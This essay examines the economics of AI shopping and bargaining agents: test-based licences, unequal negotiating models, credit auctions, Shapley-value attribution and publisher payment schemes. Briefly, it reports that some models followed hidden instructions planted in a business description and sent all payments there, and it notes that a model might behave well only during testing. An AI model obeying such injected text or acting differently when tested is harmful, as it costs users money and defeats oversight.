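Suppose a shopping model must get more than 96% of orders right. The provider pays $100,000 and may at first earn up to $100,000. Each of 100 test orders raises that limit by 2% if the model gets it right and cuts it by 48% if the model gets it wrong. For a model that is right exactly 96% of the time, the changes cancel out on average, because 0.96 × 1.02 + 0.04 × 0.52 = 1. A model that is right 99% of the time ends with an average limit of about $443,000, and one that is right 94% of the time ends with about $37,000. The provider can choose larger or smaller percentages in the same ratio, but no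 choice makes entry profitable on average for a model that is right 96% of the time or less.

This assumes that providers earn up to the limit, have no other costs and care only about average profit. About 8% of providers with a 99% model would make at least three mistakes in the test and lose money, a risk that a small firm might not take.

The main result of Singh and colleagues is that licences can separate passing models from failing ones if and only if the rule for passing meets two conditions. Any random mixture of failing models must also fail, and so must borderline cases.

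A checklist can easily break the first condition. Suppose a model must get fewer than 4% of orders wrong and leak private data in fewer than 4%. Model A gets 1% wrong and leaks data in 6%, while model B does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each order to A or B at random averages 3.5% on both measures and passes.

Customers do get the required error rates from this mixture, so one could argue that it deserves to pass, but the licences would fail anyway. The mixture's average earnings are halfway between what A and B would earn, so if they cover the fee, at least one of the failing models would earn enough to cover it alone. If the regulator makes the licences less generous to keep A and B out, it also drives away an honest single model with the same test results as the mixture.

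The regulator could instead require the two rates to add up to less than 7%. A, B and the mixture would then all fail, and licences could enforce the rule. But a model that got every order right and leaked data in 6.5% of them would pass. The regulator would have to decide whether an enforceable rule is worth letting such a model pass.

Singh and colleagues tested their licences on two image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. One often relied on the picture's background, which the simulated regulator was set up to discourage. Its licence never recovered the entry fee of 15, while the better classifier's licence rose to the maximum of 250. The experiment shows that the calculation can separate two known models in a laboratory, but it had no real providers deciding whether to enter.

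To use the scheme on shopping agents, a regulator would need test orders that resemble real ones and a reliable way to judge whether each result was right. As with certificates, a model might behave well only during the test. The regulator would also have to monitor providers' earnings to enforce the limits.

Some qualities, such as fairness, are hard to score one result at a time. In a simulation of a fairness rule, Singh and colleagues allowed a gap of less than 0.6 between the rates at which two groups received a favourable prediction. The score overstated the gap, so providers began to enter only when the true gap was about 0.45, and the rule kept out some compliant models as well as the unfair ones.

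## Sharing gains between people with unequal agents

An agent can pass every test in the last section and still bargain worse than the agent it meets. If the weaker agent sells a broken bicycle for $38 when a better one would have got $65, nobody has broken a rule and no insurer will pay the difference. Both prices come from an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran with its own staff.

### One market, run four times

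Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace where 69 employees bought and sold their belongings through AI agents. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without asking anyone for approval.

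Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because chance decided who got which model, the results can't simply reflect shrewder people choosing better agents. Only one version, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey before learning which version was real or how the versions differed.

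Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the market. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20 (the median was $12). Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in about five.

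People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06. These averages could hide complaints in both directions, because a 2 and a 6 also average 4. Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. An ordinary customer would probably find the disadvantage harder to notice, though, because they would see only one result, while these participants saw all of theirs side by side.

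Asking an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

The experiment was limited to volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, and some of them asked their agents to be nice. Their employer also made both models. The deals weren't random, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the price figures overstate how well it haggles. I expect a car dealer's agent would exploit a weak opponent more readily than a colleague's agent did, but *Project Deal* can't confirm that.

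### Bargaining between different companies' models

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested nine models in negotiations over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The seller's choice of model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the discount by at most 2.6% of the retail price. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9%. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally.

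If real shops resemble the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, consumers will be at a disadvantage, because the shop chooses the seller's agent and a better buyer's agent makes up little of the loss. In the experiment, buyers' agents also conceded more readily when they had larger budgets, even though they were told to get the lowest price. A user who tells her agent that she could spend $600 on a $500 phone may therefore pay more than one who mentions only $500.

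A later study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), suggests that calling agents "stronger" or "weaker" is too simple. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents bargained over the quantity and price in a supply contract, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. Among models from the same company, the more capable model tended to get more of the gain. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gain, while a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%.

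This ranking did not hold between models from different companies. Against other companies' flagships, Google's most capable Gemini model took 67% of the gain as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's flagship, also a highly capable model, kept only 27% as a seller. A firm that picks the model with the best general test scores might therefore get a poor negotiator for its role as buyer or seller.

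Capability had a clearer effect on avoiding bad deals. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. If we ignore the cost of delay, the strongest models also achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. So better agents increase the joint gain and don't merely take money from other people's agents.

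Settings affected how the two sides divided the gain even more than models did. The prompt told each agent how much it and its opponent would lose from delay, and these figures accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. This is consistent with *Project Deal*, where tough instructions did little, because such instructions change an agent's manner, while the delay figures change which offers are worth waiting for. Two users with the same model could get quite different deals if only one of them knows what to write in the prompt.

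Hadfield and Koh point out that tough bargaining agents could cause mutually beneficial deals to fail. A principal often gains from sending an agent that is less eager to agree than she is, and she can make a software agent as inflexible as she likes. Suppose a seller's cost is $40 and a buyer's value is $60. If the seller's agent refuses anything below $55 and the buyer's refuses anything above $45, they make no deal and lose a $20 gain, even though each side's strategy looks sensible.

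### Finding a seller before haggling

An agent also has to find sellers and choose between them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied this in a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The businesses were invented restaurants and contractors. A customer's gain from an order was

gain = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Someone who wants an $11 dish and outdoor seating might value the two together at $22. She gains $12 if her agent pays $10 at the right restaurant, and loses $10 if the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating.

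When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with a realistic search tool, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

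The agents also accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. A restaurant that answers in one second at $12 would usually beat one that answers in five seconds at $10. The marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all the offers for a few seconds and releasing them together in random order. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, and an agent might still take whichever offer it reads first.

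Weaker models were also easier to fool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business whose description contained hidden instructions, and fake awards and customer reviews also worked on the small models. The user of a cheap agent may therefore lose much more than a discount of a couple of dollars. These were 2025 models in an invented market where nobody learned from experience, so the rankings will have dated faster than the types of failure.

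### Equal credits and the envy test

Tomašev and colleagues propose a different approach for shared resources such as computing power, proprietary data and priority in a queue. A platform would give every user the same number of credits, and the users' agents would bid for the resources with those credits. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors auctioning an island's resources among themselves, each starting with the same number of clamshells. The result should pass his *envy test*, under which no one would prefer another person's bundle of resources and unspent credits to their own.

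Suppose a platform has 10 computing hours and 10 priority slots to divide between two users, A and B, and gives each of them 100 credits. A values an hour at 3 and a slot at 1, and B's values are the reverse. The price of both hours and slots settles at 10 credits, so A's agent buys all the hours and B's agent buys all the slots. Each user gets a bundle worth 30 to them, compared with 20 from an equal split. Neither would swap, since each values the other's bundle at 10.

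Now suppose that A's agent misunderstands her and reports that a slot is worth three times as much as an hour. At 10 credits each, both agents would ask for all the slots, so the price of a slot rises and the price of an hour falls until they reach 15 and 5, a ratio of three to one. An even split then costs each user 100 credits (5 × 15 + 5 × 5) and clears the market. Both users now get 20, so B loses 10 as well, although his agent did nothing wrong.

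The allocation still passes the envy test. The two bundles are identical, so even A herself, who knows what she really wants, would have no reason to swap. The test compares her bundle with B's, not with the one a competent agent would have got her.

A skilled agent can also exploit the rule. If A's agent claims that a slot is worth *twice* as much as an hour, the prices settle at about 13.3 and 6.7. A then gets all the hours and a quarter of the slots:

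| A's reported values (hour : slot) | A's bundle | B's bundle | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 (true) | 10 hours | 10 slots | 30 | 30 |
| 1 : 3 (a mistake) | 5 hours, 5 slots | 5 hours, 5 slots | 20 | 20 |
| 1 : 2 (a deliberate lie) | 10 hours, 2.5 slots | 7.5 slots | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The lie works because it makes hours, which A wants, look unwanted and so lowers their price. B still doesn't envy A, since he values her bundle at only 17.5. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general terms, warning that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources.

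In a market with thousands of users, one agent's report hardly moves the prices, so lying gains A almost nothing. A mistake by her agent can still hurt her, however. If prices stay at 10 and the agent wrongly buys 10 slots, she gets a bundle worth 10 instead of 30 and would envy anyone who bought hours. The platform could detect this by asking her, but not by asking her agent, which would report that all was well.

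Equal credits also help only those who take part, so people who have no agent, or don't want one bidding for them, would need some other arrangement. The platform would have to stop users opening several accounts to collect more credits. If users can buy credits with dollars, their credits will no longer be equal once someone buys more.

### The price of fairness

A fair division can leave people with less in total than an unfair one. The *price of fairness* is the difference between the largest total benefit that any division could achieve and the total under the fair division. As a proportion, it is

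price of fairness = (W_max − W_fair) / W_max

where W is the sum of what everyone's share is worth to them.

If everyone reports honestly, the credit auction above achieves a total of 60, the largest possible from those hours and slots. An equal split without an auction achieves only 40, which is one third less.

Even a perfectly run auction can produce less than the largest possible total value. Suppose the platform allocates only computing hours, and each of the 10 hours is worth $6 to A and $2 to B. Giving A all of them would produce $60. With equal credits, each user gets five hours, worth $30 to A and $10 to B. The total is $40, so the price of fairness is again one third.

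Side payments could recover the missing $20. If A buys B's five hours for $4 each, A ends up with $40 and B with $20, and neither would want to swap places. But any price between $2 and $6 leaves both better off, so the two agents can haggle over the price, and the better negotiator gets most of the gain. The platform has to choose between losing some of the benefit and letting bargaining skill affect the split again.

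The calculation also assumes we can add A's benefit to B's. This is easy in dollars, although a dollar figure partly reflects how much money each person has. It is harder with credits that can't be spent elsewhere, because a user's bids show which things she prefers but not whether she needs them more than someone else does. People also disagree about what is fair. Tomašev and colleagues note that preferences about fairness differ between cultures, so one rule may not suit every country where a platform operates.

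### Four ways to protect people with weaker agents

*Disclosure* would tell users how good their agents are. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that a user who gets a decent price can't see whether a better offer existed or whether the agent favours sponsored products. The company behind the agent has no incentive to tell her. *Project Deal* supports this worry, since its participants didn't clearly detect their disadvantage even when they could see the results.

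An agent's negotiating quality can be measured up to a point. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 negotiating agents against a counterpart that responds to all of them in the same way, so differences in the results come from the agents. Some models scored differently as sellers than as buyers, so a label would need a rating for each role. Liang and Xu found that an agent's share also depends on whose model it faces, which would make even these ratings a rough guide. The platform should probably show the rating to the user but not to the other side, because a seller who learns that a buyer has a weak agent can hold out for more.

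A *guaranteed minimum agent* would help people who know their agent is weak but can't pay for a better one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions such baseline services as one proposed remedy. Another is a credential that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability, though a company that profits from weak opponents has little reason to accept that.

The minimum probably needn't be the best model. In Liang and Xu's experiments, moving from the weakest group of models to the middle one removed almost all the loss-making deals. Ordinary software that rejects any loss-making contract would catch many of the same errors for less money, provided it has accurate cost figures.

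Giving everyone a top model could turn into an expensive stalemate. Suppose the stronger model costs $1 more per deal. On the *Project Deal* figures, a seller who upgrades gains $2.68 and a buyer who upgrades gains $2.45, so both will do it. But when both have upgraded, the price has moved by only 23 cents and they have spent $2 between them. (This leaves out the extra deals that Opus made, which may be worth the money.)

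*Posted prices* remove haggling. A seller who offers the bicycle to everyone at $50 gets $50 whichever model the buyer uses, but some worthwhile trades don't happen. In the earlier example of a buyer and seller with unknown values, a fixed price reduced the average gain from $14.06 to $12.50, a fairly small loss for making bargaining skill irrelevant. Somebody also has to choose the price, and a company with little competition will choose one that suits itself.

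In the credit example, fixed prices of 10 would also give A and B 30 each, and A's agent couldn't improve on that by lying. But if both users really wanted slots, they would ask for 20 slots when only 10 were available. Fixed prices also don't help an agent that takes the first offer it sees.

*Strategy-proof rules* keep prices or assignments responsive to what people want while making honesty the best policy. The second-price auction does this for one item. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, draw attention to another such rule, *deferred acceptance*, which could match workers to jobs. Each worker's agent applies to the worker's favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have room for and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections. An early acceptance isn't final,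 so a worker loses nothing by trying for a long shot first. Her best strategy is simply to rank employers honestly. (Boston adopted this rule for school places partly to protect parents who didn't know how to play the old system.)

Deferred acceptance is rare in ordinary labour markets because people have to rank many options, which they find tiresome. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could produce these rankings from a conversation or from past choices. A person who keeps saving houses near parks, for example, may care about green space without having said so.

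A strategy-proof rule removes the advantage of having an agent that is better at strategy, but not the advantage of having one that understands its user. If A's agent ranks the wrong jobs first, the rule will give her the wrong job. The problem may also grow with the number of things people care about. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of potential partners for their users. In the model, when enough characteristics matter, small errors in the clones make the result worse than meeting two people in person.

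I still favour strategy-proof rules where many people compete for the same things, because these rules don't require anyone to measure or equalise bargaining skill. When two parties haggle over one item, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out an ideal solution, so guaranteeing each party an agent of at least a modest standard and checking for loss-making deals seem more useful.

### Whether agents strengthen consumers against companies

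Unequal agents may still be an improvement on the present. A family buys a home perhaps once a decade and deals with people who sell them every week. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could narrow such gaps in experience by drawing on millions of transactions. An agent can also read every contract, question many sellers at once and keep negotiating for months, because running it costs almost nothing.

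The gains should be largest where companies profit from customers' mistakes. Suppose a phone customer pays $50 a month for data she rarely uses when a $30 plan would cover her. An agent that checks her usage and switches plans saves her $240 a year. If enough customers have such an agent, the company can no longer profit from these mistakes and has to compete on price or quality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* makes a similar case that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

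Agents might give buyers some market power. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations to force a monopolist's price down. In the earlier example of ten buyers and a seller with a cost of $40 per item, the seller's best single price was $60. If all ten buyers used an agent that recommended the item only at $50 or less, the seller would accept $50, since a $100 profit is better than none. This works only if the buyers follow the advice and, in practice, if one provider advises most of them, which would make that provider powerful too.

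Shahidi and colleagues do not promise that consumers will keep the gains. Companies can respond with more complicated prices, and they can learn more about what each customer would pay if customers' agents reveal it. Price differences between sellers mostly persisted after the internet made comparison easy, although many economists had expected them to disappear. Agents can also hinder one another. If 100 job seekers each apply for 50 jobs instead of 5, employers have ten times as many applications to read and may choose less well.

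How much a user gains from an agent depends heavily on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the user brings to every shop from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends her for use on that platform. The platform's agent may be more convenient and have better information about the platform's products, but it may steer her towards the ones that earn the platform most. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* notes that Meta's assistant, which can negotiate and complete purchases, is free. An agent can be free because advertisers pay for it, in which case its supplier has to please them as well as the user.

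The economist David Rothschild, who also worked on *Magentic Marketplace*, thinks the consumer's own agent is likely to win in the end. But in his published comment on the paper, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, he warns that platforms could keep most of the gains by preventing outside agents from communicating with businesses on their sites. Amazon's decision to block Meta's shopping agent is an early example. A right for users to bring their own agents would address this more directly than better models would, since even a very capable agent can't negotiate with a business it can't reach. Such a rule would have to let platforms refuse fraudulent agents and recover the cost of serving the rest, or platforms would have a good excuse for blocking all outside agents.

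Rothschild also argues that it is fairer to compare an agent with what the person would have done alone than with an ideal shopper who knows everything. *Project Deal* had no version in which people haggled for themselves, so it doesn't allow this comparison. A participant who lost $2.45 by having Haiku instead of Opus may still have done better than she would have with no agent, since she might never have listed the bicycle herself.

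## Paying those who contributed to a result

When an agent sells a bicycle, only the buyer and the seller have a claim on the gain, but other results have many contributors. Suppose a customer pays $120 for a market report. One firm's agent planned it, a second firm's agent supplied the sales data, and a third firm's agent checked the draft.

Dividing the money requires a record of who did what. Each agent's software can log the agents it called, the tools it ran and the pages it read, so that anyone can trace the report back to its sources. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that blockchain records could help to assign credit among agents doing scientific research. But a log of who took part doesn't show how much each agent's work mattered. The data agent would appear in the log whether it supplied the figure on which the whole report depends or a table that nobody used.

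### The Shapley value

To find out how much an agent mattered, we need to know what the others would have earned without it. Suppose the planner's work alone would sell for $60. With the data agent it would sell for $90, with the checker for $80, and with both for $120. The data agent and the checker would earn nothing without the planner.

We could pay each agent what the group would lose without it, which is $120 for the planner, $40 for the data agent and $30 for the checker. But that comes to $190, and the customer paid only $120. We could instead add the agents one at a time and pay each one what it adds when it joins. These payments always add up to $120, but each agent's share depends on the order. The data agent adds $40 if it joins last and nothing if it joins first.

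The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages these payments over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Planner | Data agent | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, data agent, checker | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Planner, checker, data agent | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Data agent, planner, checker | $90 | $0 | $30 |
| Checker, planner, data agent | $80 | $40 | $0 |
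| Data agent, checker, planner | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Checker, data agent, planner | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $88.3 | $18.3 | $13.3 |

For n participants, the share of participant i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that excludes i. The number of members in S is s, and v(S) is what S would earn. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

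Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total. Two participants that add the same amount to every group get the same share. A participant that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. If the group does two jobs, each participant's share of the combined earnings is the sum of its shares from the two jobs. This last property seems more about accounting than fairness. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Peyton Young later derived the same rule from a more intuitive principle, monotonicity, which requires that a participant's pay never falls when it adds more to every group.

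None of these properties accounts for what a contribution cost. If the data agent's firm spent $25 to collect the figures, a share of $18.3 leaves it with a loss. It would do better to stay away, and the others would then earn only $80. We could refund the firm's costs first and divide what remains, but only the firm knows its costs, and in this example every extra dollar it claims would raise its total payment by 50 cents.

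### One contributor under several names

The planner earns $60 of the $120 alone. Another $30 requires the planner and the data agent, $20 requires the planner and the checker, and the last $10 requires all three. The Shapley value divides each amount equally among the agents needed to earn it, so the data agent gets half of the $30 and a third of the $10.

Suppose the data agent's firm registers it as two agents, one with the encrypted figures and one with the key, so that neither is useful without the other. Earning the $30 now requires three agents. Two belong to the firm, so it gets $20. Earning the $10 requires four agents, so the firm gets $5. Its total rises from $18.3 to $25, although the report is no better. The planner's share falls to $82.5 and the checker's to $12.5. If the firm split the data agent into ten such agents, it would get about $35.6.

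*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that no rule can both pay every registered identity its exact Shapley value and make false identities unprofitable in all cases. A registration fee of $7 would deter the split above, which gains $6.7, but it would take more than half of the honest checker's share.

Another rule, the *Banzhaf value*, gives equal weight to every group that a participant might join. Under this rule, the data agent's firm receives $17.50 whether it registers one agent or two. But Banzhaf payments needn't add up to the total. In the example, they come to $117.50 before the firm splits its agent in two and $107.50 after. If the designer scales them up to distribute the full $120, splitting becomes profitable again.

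A contributor can also earn more by submitting copies of its own work. Suppose two archives can each supply the same fact, which is worth $12 to a report, so each gets $6. If one archive submits the fact again under a second name, three identities split the $12 equally, and the archive with two of them gets $8. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that under the Shapley value, such a copy never lowers the copier's total when each contribution adds less to a larger group.

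Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group submissions that closely resemble one another and pay each group as one participant. In their tests on synthetic data, providers who spread copies and near-copies across several accounts earned 1.74 times their honest share under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times with the remedy. Grouping by resemblance doesn't catch the data agent's split, because encrypted figures don't resemble a key. To catch it, the designer needs evidence of who owns each account, such as the directory of legal owners discussed earlier.

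### The cost of measuring contributions

Calculating each agent's share exactly requires knowing what every possible group of agents would earn. Three agents can form seven groups, but 20 can form about a million. If someone has to redo the task for each group at 10 cents a time, dividing the payment for one report among 20 contributors costs about $105,000. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) calls exact computation prohibitively expensive for this reason and lists many approximation methods.

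The most common approach is to sample orders at random. With 200 orders of 20 agents, the designer needs at most 4,000 runs, or $400. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. The designer can reduce the number of runs by stopping partway through an order once the group earns nearly the full amount, or by treating all the pages from one website as a single participant. But $400 is too much to spend on a $120 report, so the designer would have to measure a few typical jobs and apply the average shares to the rest.

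Rerunning a task is also an unreliable way to measure contributions, since a language model may write a better or worse report the second time by chance. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) adds that in long tasks, agents often can't observe what their contributions eventually lead to. It has the agents estimate their contributions and bargain over how to divide the gains, which would presumably favour the better negotiators.

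Rough estimates matter less when the shares are training scores and nobody's income depends on them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) used Shapley-based scores to train teams of tool-using agents. It reports average improvements of about 24% over single agents and 14% over other multi-agent methods.

### Letting agents pay one another

A designer who lets agents buy work from each other does not need to measure their contributions. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard and other institutions, presents such a system. Each agent consists of two prompts for the same language model, one for deciding whether to offer to act and one for doing the work. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a balance of play money.

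At each step, agents bid in an auction for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it (or to the system, if it is the first to act), and keeps any reward that its action earns. Suppose the planner bids $5, the data agent $30 and the checker $70, and the finished report earns $120. The planner pays $5 and receives $30, so it gains $25. The data agent gains $40 and the checker gains $50.

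Nobody had to work out what the report would have earned without the data agent. Splitting the data agent in two wouldn't help its owner if the other bids stayed the same, because the two halves together would still pay the planner $30 and receive $70 from the checker.

But the division now depends on the bids. If the checker bid $110, it would keep $10 and the data agent would gain $80, for the same work. In *Economy of Minds*, a new agent receives a bid slightly above its highest rival's, which guarantees it one trial, and the bid never changes after that. The bids therefore don't reflect any estimate of what the work is worth.

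In *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), money mainly determines which agents survive. Every agent pays regular rent. The system removes agents whose balance falls below zero and replaces them with new ones, often corrected versions of the failed agents. It also makes slightly altered copies of the richest agents. The population is small, with 10 to 17 agents in the tests.

On a set of mathematics problems, a society of limited agents built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9%, while a single unrestricted agent with the same model scored 51.9%. The headline result, an improvement from 15.9% to 57.0%, uses the society's best run. The society outperformed the single agent in other fields. On financial research questions, it averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for the single agent. In designing computer chips, it reduced a combined measure of energy use and delay to 39.3, compared with 43.1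 for a single agent (lower is better).

The auction may matter less than introducing replacements that learn from failed agents. When Qi and colleagues removed the auction from the financial test, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0%. When they stopped introducing the replacements, it fell to 26.0%. They haven't yet compared the society with a single model given the same computing power, although John reports that they plan to.

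Play money works as a training reward here because no principal gets richer or poorer. If the agents belonged to different firms, each would have to decide what a job was worth to its principal before bidding. *MarketBench* (2026) notes that earlier market systems worked when agents could price their own costs accurately. Language models may not be able to trade this well. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people. Prices approached the competitive level more slowly than in the human markets, or not at all, and the models missed more of the possible gains from trade.

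*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports more encouraging results from simulated markets in which agents learn how to bid. In one, agents pay publishers for news. As the agents learned, the market began sending questions to relevant publishers, and it succeeded on 73% of the last 100 tasks. Its small Gemini agents achieved 82% of the improvement that a larger Gemini model offered, at about a tenth of the cost, and both the agents and the platform made a profit. But real publishers also have to find out when an agent has used their work.

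### Charging for a visit or for a use

Websites used to let search engines copy their pages because searchers then clicked through to the site. An AI agent can read the page and answer its user directly, so the site may get no visitor and no advertising income.

In July 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began a private test of Pay Per Crawl, which charges *crawlers*, the programs that fetch web pages for AI companies. A site's owner can let a crawler in free, block it or charge a flat price per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets a "payment required" message stating the price. Cloudflare collects the money. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, the minimum price is a tenth of a cent, so a site that charged the minimum for 50,000 requests would earn $50.

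These messages can also carry a machine-readable licence. PPC Land reports that since August 2025 site owners have been able to include specific prices and licensing instructions in them. An older file called robots.txt lists what crawlers may fetch, but crawlers can ignore it. Either kind of licence matters most when there is also a way to block crawlers that refuse the terms.

Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, explains why Cloudflare came to see visits as a crude measure of value. At Pay Per Crawl's minimum price, a page earns a tenth of a cent if a crawler fetches it once and an AI company then uses it in 5,000 answers, but $5 if crawlers fetch it 5,000 times and it is never used. More than half of well-behaved crawlers' visits are to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports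 that OpenAI now pays for hints about when pages change. These hints reduce wasted visits, but under Pay Per Crawl they would also reduce a site's income.

Cloudflare therefore replaced the scheme with Pay Per Use, which entered beta testing on 30 September 2026. AI companies offer terms, and publishers accept or decline them. One early partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results. Another, You.com, lets agents buy a single piece of premium content on demand. Neither company's prices were public when Cloudflare announced the experiments in July.

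Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a scheme in which AI companies report their own uses and Cloudflare then bills them. This gives the companies a reason to under-report. Suppose a company uses an article in 10,000 answers at 1 cent each but reports only 6,000. It saves $40, and the publisher can't easily tell, because the company generates the answers on its own computers. If an audit had a 20% chance of catching this and never accused an honest company, the penalty would have to be at least $200 to offset the $40 saving.

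Google is piloting a scheme that pays publishers when their content "contributes significantly" to an answer while Google's software is writing it, and Google decides what counts. Search Engine Journal's *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* reports that publishers see a monthly total but no breakdown. In Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026, publishers set the licence terms and receive usage reports.

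| Scheme | What triggers a payment | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | Delivery of a page to a crawler that accepts the price | Site owner |
| Pay Per Use | A use that the AI company defines and reports | AI company offers, publisher accepts or declines |
| Google's pilot | A significant contribution to an answer, as judged by Google | Google |
| Microsoft's marketplace | "Delivered value", with no published unit | Publisher |

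Perplexity and ProRata, which both run AI search services, share revenue with publishers. Suppose a company puts $1 million into a pool and divides it in proportion to how often it uses each publisher's work. A site with 1% of the uses gets $10,000, and it can't increase its payment by splitting itself into two sites. But if other publishers use bots to ask enough fake questions to double the total number of uses, its payment falls to $5,000.

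A pool also doesn't distinguish original work from copies. If a newspaper uncovers a story and nine sites rewrite it, an AI company could use any of the ten. The Shapley value would give each a tenth, although the newspaper may have spent $10,000 on the investigation. Burnat and Davidson discuss a version of the Shapley value by Lee and colleagues that accounts for which work came first. This version requires a reliable record of which works derive from which, and the sites that rewrite stories have no reason to provide one.

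### Who is left unpaid

Most websites have no deal with an AI company. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They describe these as largely bespoke and unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. They write for Cloudflare, which benefits if publishers want its tools, but their estimate is not flattering to those tools. Google's pilot had reached at least dozens of publishers by September. Its older programmes, which pay for content in other ways, cover thousands of news outlets but do little for a hobbyist's site about bicycle repair.

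A small site can set a price for agents, but they may not pay it. A writer for Search Engine Journal set up his site to charge agents 1 cent a page through x402. By mid-September 2026, only his own agents had paid, using test money with no real value. Blocking agents that don't pay gives them little reason to start if they can get the same information elsewhere for free.

Sites also could not easily refuse Google. Weiss and colleagues point out that Google used one crawler for both search and AI, and that it accounts for about 88% of websites' referral visitors. A publisher that blocked the crawler to avoid unpaid use in AI answers would also risk losing those visitors. A scheme can look individually rational on these terms only because a site that stays out risks losing so many visitors. Cloudflare has since announced controls, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that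 let sites stay discoverable while refusing AI training.

The schemes from Google, Ceramic.ai and You.com pay for content used in answers or search results, but not for training, which accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026. Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026). This may help a site negotiate over future work, but it can't recover pages that AI companies have already copied.

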